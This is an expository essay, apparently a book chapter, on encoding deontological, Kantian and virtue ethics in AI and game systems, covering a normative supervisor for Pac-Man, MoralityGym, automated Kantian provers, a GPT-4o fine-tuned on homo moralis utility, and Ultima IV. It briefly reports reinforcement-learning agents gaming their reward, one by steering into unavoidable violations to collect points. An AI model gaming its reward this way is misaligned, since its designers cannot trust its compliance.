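Another answer is that the rule covers only what the healer chooses to do to Ana, so a healer robbed by bandits has not betrayed her. This seems right about the robbery, but a promise to treat someone presumably includes a duty not to take needless risks with their medicine. The most plausible position is probably an absolute ban on deliberately breaking the promise, together with a duty of care that requires the healer to weigh the size of a risk against the reasons for taking it. This duty brings back some of the weighing that an absolute rule was supposed to exclude.

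### What to do once a rule is broken

A *contrary-to-duty obligation* applies when someone has violated another obligation. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives an example from driving. Drivers should keep 10 metres from the cars in front and behind. If the car behind is closer than that, the driver should slow down to leave more room in front. A program that only deletes forbidden actions can't represent this, because it has no description of what to do after a violation.

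Such rules belong to *deontic logic*, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. O(p) means p is obligatory, F(p) means p is forbidden, and P(p) means p is permitted. Forbidding p is the same as requiring not-p. O(p | q) means p is obligatory if q holds. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) calls such a norm *activated* when the program can infer q from the information it has. Despite its name, deontic logic doesn't commit anyone to deontology. For example, *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) bases its constraints on a deontic logic called Expected Act Utilitarianism.

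Even logicians have trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations. In Forrester's paradox, Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. Smith then murders Jones, so the sensible conclusion is that he ought to do it gently. But nobody can murder gently without murdering, so in simple deontic logics an obligation to murder gently implies an obligation to murder, which contradicts the original prohibition.

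Giving each rule its own penalty avoids the contradiction. Suppose the healer loses 10 points for breaking the promise and 3 more for breaking it without telling Ana. With twelve strangers to treat, breaking the promise and telling her scores 2, treating Ana scores 1, and breaking the promise silently scores −1, so the program breaks the promise and tells her.

In *defeasible* deontic logic, new information can overturn a conclusion. Strict rules always hold, defeasible rules hold unless something overrides them, and defeaters can only block a conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses the example of a red light, where a driver must not proceed but may turn right if it is safe. The ban is a defeasible rule and the permission is a defeater. The program also needs definitions, such as "turning right counts as proceeding" and "moving within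 1 metre of another object counts as unsafe". Someone could write threshold deontology the same way, with a defeasible rule that the healer must treat Ana and a defeater that applies when twelve or more strangers would die.

### Pac-Man and the ghosts

In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues used this logic to control an agent in a version of *Pac-Man* (*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*). The agent moves through a maze and gets 10 points for each food pellet, plus 500 for eating them all. It loses if it touches either of the two ghosts, but after it eats a "power pellet", the ghosts are scared for a while and it can eat them for 200 points each. Following earlier researchers, Neufeld and colleagues made a "vegan" version in which Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.

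The agent had already learned to play for points. Before each move, a separate program called a *normative supervisor* translated the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into logical statements. It counted moving north as eating a ghost if a scared ghost was within reach of the next cell to the north. Because ghosts move at random, the supervisor treated any move that could lead to eating one as if it would. If a theorem prover concluded that Pac-Man must not go north, the supervisor removed that move, and the agent picked the best of the others.

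When every move was forbidden, the supervisor scored each move by the number of norms it complied with minus the number it violated, and let the agent choose among the highest-scoring moves. This "lesser evil" calculation is crude because it treats two trivial violations as worse than one serious one.

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, repeated the test with more games:

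| Test | Games | Won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, no supervisor | 100 | 87% | 1,503.5 | 1.70 |
| 2021, supervisor | 100 | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0 |
| 2022, no supervisor | 1,000 | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 1.74 |
| 2022, supervisor | 1,000 | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.043 |

The supervisor nearly eliminated ghost-eating without making Pac-Man lose more often. Almost all the remaining violations occurred when Pac-Man was in a passage with a scared ghost on each side. Neufeld and colleagues proved that the only other position with no permitted move was a dead end with a scared ghost at the entrance.

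A "vegetarian" Pac-Man was allowed to eat orange ghosts but not blue ones, yet it ate a blue ghost if both entered a power pellet's cell at the same moment. The pellet made the ghost scared only after the supervisor had checked the move, so no rule had applied. Neufeld and colleagues compare this to someone whose act turns out badly because circumstances changed after they committed to it. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) later rewrote the vegan and vegetarian rules in another logical language, but Pac-Man could still eat a pellet and then a ghost in this way.

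The researchers also tried to prevent violations by keeping Pac-Man away from power pellets. It ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games. When they put whole regions around the pellets off limits, it lost every game because those regions contained some of the food. The poor results were partly because the agent had learned its policy without the supervisor, so it kept trying to go where it wasn't allowed and sometimes stood still until a ghost caught it.

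Another version permitted Pac-Man to eat any ghost once it had broken the rule. Pac-Man broke the rule in 55 of 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts, more than twice as many as under the plain ban. Neufeld and colleagues think the extra points taught the agent to get into positions where eating a ghost was unavoidable. They suggest that agents should not collect rewards from violations.

They also tested a contrary-to-duty obligation, which required Pac-Man to be standing still if it did eat a ghost. In a position where Pac-Man could not avoid violating the ban, the supervisor now recommended only stopping, since moving would break both rules. The rule has no moral point, but the test shows that the logic can handle the structure of Forrester's example.

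### Penalties that enforce a ranking

Later work moved the norms into training, so that the agent could learn to plan around them. In Neufeld's 2022 paper, the supervisor penalized the agent for forbidden moves instead of blocking them. In a small *Pac-Man* game, adding up points and penalties produced the same policy as ranking the norm first. The healer example shows how this can happen. With five strangers, any penalty above 4 makes the healer keep the promise, just as a ranking would. The two programs could behave differently only if there were more strangers.

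In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) penalise an agent for violating rules instead of rewarding it for complying. They do this because a rule such as "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop" is technically satisfied whenever there are no pedestrians. An agent that earns a reward each time may learn to put off finishing its task and collect rewards on an empty road.

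In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan compute the smallest penalties that make an agent follow a given ranking of duties. Their test agent is a merchant that gathers wood and ore to sell at a market. Its highest duty is to reach the market before sunset, and its second is to avoid dangerous areas, but the only way to the market goes through one. Given only the second duty, the merchant circles near home until time runs out. Given both, it crosses the dangerous area on the way to the market but avoids another that would have led to more resources.

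The penalties for this ranking were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the more important duty has the smaller penalty. This is presumably because the merchant also earns rewards at the market, so a smaller penalty is enough to make it go there. The size of a penalty is therefore not a measure of how important the designer considers a duty. The penalties also don't carry over to other environments, just as the healer's penalty of 10 doesn't work for twelve strangers. Computing the penalties for just two norms took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

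Neufeld and colleagues prove that if the norms don't conflict, an agent with the best policy commits as few violations as possible over time, with later ones counting for less. A deontologist might not want this guarantee, because the agent would break one promise today to avoid breaking two tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would also break two promises in ten moves' time (2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.70) rather than one now.

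The 2026 paper by Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler extends the method to neural networks and gives up the strict ranking. To avoid the car that never leaves the garage, they let a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a small loss on a higher one. They search for penalties that maximise

average game score + Σ bʳ × compliance with each norm

where the game score is a fraction of the maximum, compliance is 1 if the agent never violates the norm, and r is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms. If b is very large, the ranking is strict, and if b is close to 1, everything counts about equally. They used 10.

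In a smaller maze, agents without norms ate about 3.7 of a possible 4 ghosts per game. With the vegan norm against eating ghosts, two learning algorithms reduced this to 0.009 and 0.005. A further test added a conflicting, more important duty to eat a ghost before the score reached 100. The better algorithm violated that duty in about 4% of games and ate 1.03 ghosts per game, close to the one ghost the duty required. The other violated it in about 40% of games and won only 18%. Both algorithms had the same norms, so most of the failures came from the learning algorithm.

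### MoralityGym

Rosen and colleagues' MoralityGym tests how well agents follow ranked norms in 98 environments based on the trolley problem. The agent is a robot on a grid that can move, wait, pull levers and push characters. It gets 100 points for reaching its goal, loses 100 if it is harmed, and loses a little for each step. The moral score is separate, so an agent can do its task perfectly and still get a low moral score.

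A norm in MoralityGym has four parts:

- A **signature**, which names what the norm is about, such as pushing someone to their death.
- An **adherence function**, which measures from 0 to 1 how much a policy does this.
- A **force**, which is a number that gives the norm's priority. No two norms in a chain can have the same force.
- A **modality**, which says whether the norm requires the behaviour or prohibits it.

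The score M for a required behaviour is the adherence, and for a prohibited one it is 1 minus the adherence. Rosen and colleagues arrange norms in a *morality chain* from strongest to weakest and combine their scores in a weighted average. The weakest norm has weight 1, and each norm above it has

weight = (sum of all lower weights + 1) / β

where β is the smallest difference in a score that the designer considers significant. With two norms and β = 0.01, the upper one has weight (1 + 1) / 0.01 = 200. A third norm above them would have weight (200 + 1 + 1) / 0.01 = 20,200.

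In one environment, a trolley is heading for five people. The robot can do nothing, pull a lever that diverts the trolley towards three others, or push one person in front of it. One norm prohibits harming someone personally, and the other prohibits deaths, measured as a fraction of five. The formula gives these scores:

| Action | Personal harm, M | Deaths, M | Personal harm ranked first | Deaths ranked first |
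|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | 1 | 0 | 200 / 201 ≈ 0.995 | 1 / 201 ≈ 0.005 |
| **Pull the lever** | 1 | 0.4 | 200.4 / 201 ≈ **0.997** | 81 / 201 ≈ 0.403 |
| **Push** | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 / 201 ≈ 0.004 | 160 / 201 ≈ **0.796** |

Reversing the chain changes the best action from the lever to the push. A weakness of the weighted average is that an agent can get an almost perfect score while ignoring every norm but the top one. With personal harm ranked first, letting five people die scores 0.995, and pulling the lever, so that three other people die instead, scores 0.997.

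The top norm still has a finite weight, so an action with a small risk of violating it can score higher than doing nothing. An action certain to violate it never can, because the lower norm adds at most 1 point, however many people are in danger. Suppose the robot could save all five people with a 0.4% chance of knocking a bystander to their death. This scores 200 × 0.996 + 1 = 200.2 before dividing by 201, and doing nothing scores 200. Taking the risk therefore has the higher weighted average, while a true lexicographic order would forbid it. Allowing the risk seems sensible, and it would let the car out of the garage, but risks below 0.5% are allowed only because β is 0.01.

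Rosen and colleagues trained four agents, all based on a widely used learning algorithm or its relatives, and compared them with random play. They used four chains, two of which rank only harms (to humans, then animals, then robots, with harm to the agent itself added in one). The other two put a ban on personally harming a human at the top. These are the average scores across 14 combinations of chain and scenario:

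| Agent | How the norms enter training | Range of scores | Better than random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PPO** | They don't | 0.019–0.520 | 2 of 14 |
| **PPO Shaped** | As a penalty | 0.786–0.996 | 14 of 14 |
| **PPO-Lagrangian** | As a cap, enforced by a penalty that adjusts during training | 0.019–0.764 | 1 of 14 |
| **CPO** | As a cap, which limits each update to the policy | 0.470–0.906 | 12 of 14 |

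The penalty worked better than either kind of cap in every scenario. The agents came from different software libraries, with different settings, and the researchers describe the penalty as expert-designed, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two ideas. The results do show that an agent given a cap of zero violations can still learn to behave worse than chance. Random play scored 0.955 in one scenario, probably because a robot that moves at random rarely pushes anyone.

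The training signal also departs from deontology by penalizing the act of pushing someone only the first time the robot does it in an episode. Any further deaths still add to the total harm, but a second push doesn't count as another violation, even though the second victim has the same complaint as the first.

Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that MoralityGym can't represent tragic dilemmas between equally strong duties, because every norm in a chain must have a different force. They list possible chains for about forty other cases. For the Heinz dilemma, in which a man considers stealing a drug to save his wife, the chain ranks life above property, and a healer who followed it would have a reason to steal the doses. For *Sophie's Choice*, in which a mother must decide which of her children will die, the entry is "No morally acceptable choice", which a program can't use because it isn't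 a ranking.

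## Testing whether everyone could act the same way

The vegan Pac-Man and MoralityGym used norms that their designers chose by hand, and neither program could distinguish a sensible norm from a silly one. Immanuel Kant thought people could work out their duties from a single principle, the *categorical imperative*. It is categorical because it binds people whatever they want. A program that could apply it would need only facts about the world and a description of what someone was about to do, not a list of duties.

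### The universal law and the humanity formula

The *formula of universal law*, one of several ways Kant stated the principle, tells people to act only on a maxim that they could also will as a law for everyone. A maxim includes the purpose of the action, as in "I will make a false promise in order to get money". To test it, a person imagines a world in which everyone with that purpose acts that way, and asks whether they could, without contradiction, will that world and still act on the maxim in it. Olson (2026) points out in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* that this test differs from the golden rule because it doesn't matter whether the person would like living in that world.

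Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction Kant meant:

- **Logical.** The act becomes impossible. Nobody can make a false promise in a world where promising has died out. But murder doesn't depend on any convention, so it stays possible however many people commit it.
- **Teleological.** The practice conflicts with purposes that rational beings have by nature, such as happiness. This covers murder, but only for someone who accepts that there are such purposes.
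- **Practical.** The act stops working as a means to the person's own purpose. Someone who murders a rival to get a job couldn't keep the job securely if everyone did the same.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends the practical reading, and the programs below that test universal laws use it.

Refusing ever to help anyone, in order to have more free time, fails the test less directly. Nobody survives infancy without help, so a person who wills a world without help wills a world in which they could not have survived, and they need to be alive to have any purpose. Kantians call this a contradiction in the will, and it leads to an *imperfect* duty to help some people some of the time. The false promise is a contradiction in conception, which leads to a *perfect* duty that allows no discretion about when to follow it.

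The *humanity formula* is the rule never to treat people merely as means, but always at the same time as ends. The word "merely" allows a patient to use a healer as a means of getting well, as long as the patient also respects the healer's own purposes.

### Checking a false promise step by step

*Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2006) considered three ways a computer might apply the categorical imperative. The computer could deduce verdicts directly from facts, reason with commonsense rules that allow exceptions, or deliberate the way people do when they revise their beliefs to keep them coherent. In 2018, *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* noted that Powers had not worked out the details, so the universal law test was effectively still an open problem. *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* (McDonald, 2022) comments on another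 plan by Kim, John Hooker and Donaldson to write principles of universalisation and autonomy in a deontic logic.

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, produced a working program by adding the universal law test to a deontic logic in Isabelle, software that finds and checks proofs. A maxim has three parts: the circumstances C, the act A and the goal G. For example, "When I am short of cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, to get some easy money." The test then needs four definitions:

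- A person *wills* a maxim if they do A whenever C holds.
- The maxim is *effective* if G comes about when the person wills it, and not otherwise.
- It is *not universalisable* if it stops being effective when everyone wills it.
- If it is not universalisable, it is prohibited.

Olson uses a logic that also represents causes, which makes the reasoning easier to follow. Karli wants money to travel and considers promising Jan to repay it, with no intention of doing so. The program needs three facts:

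1. At least one other person wants money to travel.
2. A promise to repay gets the money only if the lender believes it.
3. Lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

The check then has four steps:

1. **Replace the names.** The maxim becomes "everyone who wants money to travel makes a false promise to someone".
2. **Work out what follows.** By fact 1, someone else makes a false promise. By fact 3, nobody believes promises any more. By fact 2, a false promise no longer gets the money.
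3. **Add Karli's own maxim.** In acting on it, she takes her false promise to be a way of getting the money.
4. **Compare.** Karli wills a world in which her false promise gets the money and also doesn't. This is a contradiction, so the maxim is impermissible.

The method is attractive because it doesn't start from the claim that lying is wrong. But the third fact is much too strong. It implies that Karli's false promise alone would stop every lender believing anyone, so the program could derive the contradiction without universalising the maxim. Real lenders still trust borrowers even though some lie. Olson accepts that promising survives occasional failures and plans to add terms like "few" and "most" to the logic. Powers's commonsense rules with exceptions might also help.

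Singh's program prohibits lying but permits joking. A lie achieves its goal only if someone believes it, and the program assumes that nobody would believe a statement that everyone made falsely. A joke can amuse people who know it's untrue. The program also permits lying to a murderer who comes to the door looking for a victim. Korsgaard reaches the same verdict by arguing that the murderer must be hiding his intentions, so the maxim is really one of lying to a liar. Singh entered the assumptions behind that argument, but according to a comment in the code, the proof didn't use them because they were too weak to produce a prohibition.

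To check the program against the philosophy, Singh wrote eight tests, such as whether obligations ever contradict each other and whether the program can prohibit natural acts like killing. The program passed all eight, the logic without the added axiom passed none, and a formalisation from the 1970s passed two. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new program because Singh used the tests while developing it.

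The healer's choice is harder to test than a false promise. Suppose the healer who chooses B (treat the five strangers) acts on the maxim "When I can save more people, I will break a promise in order to save them." If every healer did this and the doses still saved the strangers, the maxim would pass. But if sick people stopped coming to healers they couldn't trust, the maxim would defeat its purpose and fail. The verdict therefore depends on the same forecast the rule consequentialist needed. Option C (steal more doses) probably fails, because if everyone short of medicine stole it, the healer couldn't hold on to the stolen doses either.

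A maxim also includes the goal, so the healer who treats Ana to keep a promise and the one who treats her because she is rich no longer produce the same entry. Someone still has to tell the program each healer's goal. Even then, the program might not condemn the second healer, because favouring rich patients for their money still brings in money when everyone does it.

### Treating people as means

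The 2018 paper by Lindner and Bentzen turns the humanity formula into a calculation. It adds to HERA's causal models a list of the people each action or consequence benefits or harms. An action treats a person as an *end* if at least one of its goals benefits that person and none of them harms them. The paper gives two readings of treating someone as a *means*. On the narrow reading, an action does this if something that affects the person helps bring about a goal. On the broad reading, any consequence that affects the person is enough. An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

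In the trolley case, the narrow reading permits pulling the lever, since the one death does nothing to save the five. The broad reading forbids it, because pulling the lever affects the one person and no goal of the action benefits that person. Both readings let Bob amputate his own leg to survive but forbid him to kill himself to escape pain, because the model lists survival, but not death, as good for him. Someone who supports assisted dying would dispute that omission.

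The verdict on the healer's choice depends on a similar entry. Ana would also have died if the healer had done nothing, so HERA doesn't count option B as a cause of her death, and both readings permit B. If the modeller adds that breaking the promise harms Ana in itself, both readings forbid B, because the healer now saves the strangers through an act that harms Ana, and none of the healer's goals benefits her. Olson objects that the method rests on an informal and subjective idea of how actions affect people. Lindner and Bentzen say they wanted to contribute to machine ethics, not to get Kant exactly right.

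### What if the other player did the same?

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull put the universal law question into a formula in 2013, when they studied which preferences evolution would favour if people tend to meet others like themselves. They called the resulting agent *homo moralis*. If the agent chooses x and the other player chooses y, its utility is

u(x, y) = (1 − k) × π(x, y) + k × π(x, x)

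Here π(x, y) is the agent's actual payoff, and π(x, x) is what it would get if the other player did the same. The number k, from 0 to 1, is the weight the agent gives to π(x, x). If k is 0, the agent is purely self-interested.

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the first section, the utilities are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | (1 − k) × 3 + k × 3 = 3 | (1 − k) × 1 + k × 3 = 1 + 2k |
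| **Defect** | (1 − k) × 4 + k × 2 = 4 − 2k | (1 − k) × 2 + k × 2 = 2 |

Cooperating is better against a cooperator when 3 > 4 − 2k and against a defector when 1 + 2k > 2, so it is better in both cases when k is more than one half. An agent with k = 0.6 therefore cooperates even with a partner who is certain to defect. The formula contains no rule against defecting, whereas the deontological reward of Tennant and colleagues penalises a particular kind of defection.

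John Roemer, another economist, builds the question into the definition of equilibrium. In an ordinary (Nash) equilibrium, no player would gain by changing their own action alone. In Roemer's *Kantian equilibrium*, no player would want everyone to scale their actions up or down by the same factor. Suppose two fishers share a lake, and each catches 12 fish per hour, minus one for every hour the two fish in total. In the Nash equilibrium, each fishes for 4 hours and catches 4 × (12 − 8) = 16 fish. In a Kantian equilibrium, each fishes for 3 hours and catches 3 × (12 − 6) = 18 fish. Either could catch 20 by fishing a fourth hour while the other stopped at three, but neither would want both to fish a fourth hour, because each would then catch only 16.

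A Kantian equilibrium isn't necessarily fair. If one fisher works 2 hours and the other 4, they catch 12 and 24. This is also a Kantian equilibrium, because neither would want both to fish proportionally more or less.

### Training a language model on the formula

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, on choices calculated from this utility. They made a "moral" version with k = 0.5 and a "rational" one that maximised only its own payoff. Each was trained on 400 examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. The payoffs varied, and each example included the calculation as well as the answer. For the calculations, the researchers assumed that other players cooperate as often as people did in an earlier experiment. For 80%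 of the examples, they kept only games in which the intended agent would choose differently from other types, such as an altruist.

They then tested the models on six versions of the game, 50 times each. These are the average rates of cooperation:

| Player | When moving first | After the other cooperates | After the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| **GPT-4o, no extra training** | 97% | 98% | 2% |
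| **Rational version** | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **Moral version** | 98% | 89% | 6% |

The rational version should not have cooperated when moving first, given how it expected others to respond. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training examples contained too many games in which cooperating first was the best move.

The moral version behaves much like untrained GPT-4o until the payoffs change. In five of the six games it always returned cooperation, but in the other it did so only 32% of the time. In that game, mutual cooperation pays 45 each, and betraying a cooperator pays the betrayer 90 and the victim 10. If everyone cooperates when moving first and betrays when moving second, a player equally likely to have either role gets (90 + 10) / 2 = 50 on average. This is more than the 45 from mutual cooperation, so betraying a cooperator scores higher under the formula. The drop to 32% therefore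 shows that the model had learned something of the formula and not just to cooperate.

The moral version learned less about other games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes an equal or unequal split of a sum, and both get very little if the other rejects it. According to Lu and colleagues, a Kantian agent should propose the unequal split and accept any offer. The moral version always proposed an equal split and accepted unequal ones only 49% of the time. The researchers estimated k from its choices in all the games and got 0.41, close to the target of 0.5 and well above the 0.05 for untrained GPT-4o. The estimate for the rational version was 0.17, although its target was 0.

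Lu and colleagues also asked the models about driverless cars that must either hit pedestrians or sacrifice their passengers. With ten pedestrians and one passenger, all three models said every time that sacrificing the passenger was the moral choice, as did 74–79% of people. They differed more when asked, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to buy a car that always saves the most lives:

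| Respondent | Riding with a family member | Riding with a coworker |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 27 | 36.5 |
| **GPT-4o, no extra training** | 65.8 | 71.4 |
| **Rational version** | 20 | 87.5 |
| **Moral version** | 65.9 | 67 |

Lu and colleagues see the moral version's steady answers as a sign that it treats everyone alike. But GPT-4o gave nearly the same answers without the training, so the training may have had little to do with their steadiness. The clearest change was in the rational version, whose answers were far less favorable to buying the car when a relative was on board, even though nothing in its training mentioned families.

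In the last experiment, two copies of a model set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. One prompt told them to protect long-run profit, and another pointed out that undercutting a rival brings more sales. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both products would charge 1.93. These are the average prices in the last 20 rounds of three runs:

| Pair of sellers | Prompt about long-run profit | Prompt about undercutting |
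|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o, no extra training** | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| **Rational version** | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| **Moral version** | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The formula for Kantian preferences implies high prices, although Lu and colleagues describe the moral version's low prices as consistent with those preferences. A seller who asks "what if my rival charged the same?" finds that profit is highest when both charge 1.93. For two sellers with k = 0.5, the experiment's demand formula gives an equilibrium price of about 1.71, well above the competitive level. Low prices help customers, but customers aren't players in this game, and their welfare doesn't count in the formula for Kantian preferences. The moral version may have learned a vaguer lesson, such as not exploiting people, or the difference may be partly noise, since each prompt had only three runs.

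### A universalisation prompt in a shared lake

A designer can also put the question in a prompt. In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues released in 2024, five language-model agents fish in a shared lake. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and the fish left each month double, up to that limit. From a full lake, the five agents can take 10 tons each without shrinking the stock. Most models of the time fished until the stock collapsed, and even the best kept their resource going in fewer than 54% of runs. The models did considerably better when the prompt told them how much everyone could take before the stock would start to fall.

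In a 2025 replication, Curvo and colleagues found that large models could cooperate with or without this prompt, while smaller ones failed without it. One explanation is that the prompt supplied the 10-ton figure, so the models didn't have to calculate it. An agent without that figure can't consider what would happen if everyone exceeded it, even if it would be willing to act on the answer.

### Who describes the maxim?

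The universal law test is applied to a description of an act, so describing the same act differently can change the verdict. Singh's example is the maxim "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some ..." It passes because too few people have that name for their lies to destroy anyone's trust. Olson notes that a murder might pass if the program received it as "destroying a collection of cells", which is accurate but incomplete. A description can also make an innocent act fail. "When I am a man, I will marry a man" seems to fail, because there would be no more children if all men did so. Kantians reply that the real maxim is "When I love a man, I will marry him", which everyone could follow.

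Their general answer is that a maxim is the principle a person actually acts on, not just any true description of the act. John Doe would presumably lie under any other name, so his name isn't part of his maxim. A researcher could check this in a simulated agent by changing only its name and seeing whether the policy still chooses to lie. This test would exclude details that don't affect the agent's choice, but it wouldn't help with an agent whose policy did depend on its name.

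Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims to prevent this kind of tailoring, while agreeing that context matters in moral reasoning. The philosophers Barbara Herman and Onora O'Neill think that choosing the right description probably takes moral judgment. If so, the program still depends on human intuitions about right and wrong, though on fewer than a hand-written list of duties does.

### Is it still Kant if the payoffs decide?

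*Homo moralis* avoids the problem of description because the game has already defined the possible actions. But it judges a universal practice by its payoff. In the game where betrayal was the better practice, an agent with k = 1 would betray a partner who trusted it, because that practice yields 50 points and mutual cooperation yields 45. If mutual cooperation yielded 51, the same agent would cooperate. Kant would ask whether people can consistently will a practice of betraying those who trust them, and the answer doesn't depend on whether cooperation yields 45 points or 51.

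In a game where both players have the same options and payoffs, an agent with k = 1 is also hard to tell apart from a rule consequentialist, since both choose the practice that works out best if everyone follows it. With a lower k, the agent weighs morality against its own gain. An agent with k = 0.4 defects in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma because its own gain outweighs the universal law question, but Kant didn't think personal gain could outweigh duty.

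Defenders can answer that looking at results doesn't make a test consequentialist. On Korsgaard's reading, we also consider what would happen if everyone made false promises, but only to find out whether the promise would still achieve its purpose. A practice could therefore pass even if it made everyone miserable. *Homo moralis* also differs from an act consequentialist because it gives weight to payoffs in a world it may know will never exist.

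The first answer works well for Singh's and Olson's programs, which look for a contradiction and don't measure how good the universal practice would be. It works less well for *homo moralis*, which ranks practices by their payoffs. A designer could include honesty or respect for persons in the payoffs, so that betrayal scored badly, but would then have to decide in advance how much each was worth, and the duty would no longer come from the formula.

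## Character as traits, habits and learned tendencies

To represent virtue ethics, a designer has to model the person who acts, over enough time for that person to have a character. This differs from the universal law test, which applies to the principle behind a single act.

Most of the systems below draw on Aristotle's account of character, which includes stable dispositions, practical wisdom, acting for the right reasons, and habituation. People become generous by giving, as builders learn by building, and the trait then shapes their later acts. Many virtues lie at a mean between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and recklessness, but the mean isn't always the midpoint. In Aristotle's example, a helping of food that suits the wrestler Milo is too much for a beginner. Finding the mean in a particular case takes practical wisdom, which Aristotle thought young people lack because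 it comes from experience.

Reinforcement learning roughly resembles the formation of character through habit. A policy is a set of tendencies, and training strengthens those that lead to reward, but it has no obvious counterpart to acting for the right reasons.

### Eight hidden scores in Ultima IV

In *Ultima IV*, a fantasy role-playing game, the player tries to become a model of virtue known as the Avatar. Its designer, Richard Garriott, derived eight virtues from the possible combinations of truth, love and courage. Honesty comes from truth alone, justice from truth and love, and spirituality from all three. The absence of all three produced pride. Garriott explains in Ultima Codex's *Eight Virtues* that pride isn't a virtue, so the game uses its opposite, humility.

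According to Ultima Codex's *Karma*, each virtue's hidden score starts at 50 or more, and the virtue that the player favoured in the opening questions starts at 65. Ultima Codex's *Ultima IV walkthrough* lists the acts that change them, including these:

| Act | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|
| Giving to a beggar | Compassion +2, honour +3 |
| Attacking a creature that isn't evil | Compassion −5, justice −3, honour −3 |
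| Letting such a creature flee | Compassion +1, justice +1 |
| Fleeing from an evil enemy | Valour −2, sacrifice −2 |
| Cheating the seller of magical ingredients | Justice −10, honour −10 |
| Giving blood at a healer's, or refusing | Sacrifice +5, or −5 |
| Speaking humbly, or proudly | Humility +10, or −5 |

An older version of the walkthrough on Ultima Codex advises players to raise honesty by overpaying that seller and leaving chests in towns shut.

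To complete a virtue in *Ultima IV*, the player must reach a score of 100 in it and meditate for three cycles at its shrine. This earns one eighth of Avatarhood, and the player needs all eight eighths to finish the game. The player can also lose an eighth. In the version of the game included in ScummVM, a program that runs old games on modern computers, a function adjusts the scores after each act and sends a "lost eighth" notice if the player has lost one.

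This design avoids a weakness of the single moral scale, because extra compassion can't make up for missing honesty. Some ancient philosophers went further and held that nobody fully has one virtue without having the others. Players also need a little judgment about situations, since running from a harmless creature counts as compassion and running from an evil one counts as cowardice. But the game defines in advance which creatures are evil, and its scores have no mean between deficiency and excess, so a player can't lose compassion by giving too much.

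The design is weakest at representing habituation. A player's post on the forum of the game shop GOG explains that only the number of gifts matters, so ten gifts of one coin raise compassion more than one gift of ten. At 2 points per gift, a player can raise compassion from 50 to 100 with 25 coins. ScummVM's version slows this down. In the bug report *ULTIMA4*, a player named bliznik complained that paying the ingredient seller honestly raised the score only once per visit. A developer replied that some repeated good deeds count again only after the player's total number of steps passes a multiple of 16. The original had no such limit, as bliznik remembered it. Walking between gifts doesn't make anyone more compassionate. The hidden scores work best on players who don't know the rules, because those players aren't trying to earn points.

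### Traits that make some acts harder

In *Ultima IV*, acts change the scores, but the scores don't make it harder to act badly. An Avatar with 100 compassion can attack a harmless creature as easily as anyone else. In *Crusader Kings III*, a strategy game Paradox released in 2020, traits discourage some acts. The player controls a medieval ruler with a few personality traits, most acquired in childhood, and the ruler gains stress by acting against them. A compassionate ruler gains stress by executing a prisoner, and a greedy one by giving money away. Enough stress causes a mental breakdown, after which the ruler may take up a habit such as heavy drinking.

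The player can still order the execution, but the ruler's character is now a reason not to. The same mechanism can represent a choice in which both options cause stress. If a designer made the healer both honest and compassionate, treating the five strangers (B) would cause stress because it breaks a promise, and treating Ana (A) would cause stress because the five die. None of the scores in the earlier sections could represent that a good person finds the choice hard.

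Stress can also distinguish characters who do the same thing. A generous ruler gives a gift without strain, while a greedy ruler gains stress from giving the same gift. Aristotle similarly distinguished people who act well gladly from people who have to overcome a contrary desire. The game's rules don't favour virtue, though. A sadistic ruler relieves stress by torturing people, and each religion in the game has its own list of virtuous and sinful traits. The rules also don't capture the player's own reasons, since someone who spares a prisoner may be doing so to protect the ruler's health.

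### Choices that change nothing

Some choices in games have no drawback for the player and no effect on the story. Nay and Zagal argue in *Meaning without Consequence* (2017) that such choices can still matter morally because they express the player's character. Vishwanath and Omlin (2026), in *Fog of Love*, cite their work and name *Life is Strange* and *Mass Effect* as games that get players to reflect on their virtues through choices that don't affect the outcome.

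Suppose the healer has chosen B, and the player now decides whether to tell Ana the truth and apologize, tell her a comforting lie, or say nothing. She dies that night in every case, and nobody else hears of the conversation. A program that counts survivors gives the three options the same score. A virtue ethicist may think this conversation reveals more about the healer than the choice of patient did.

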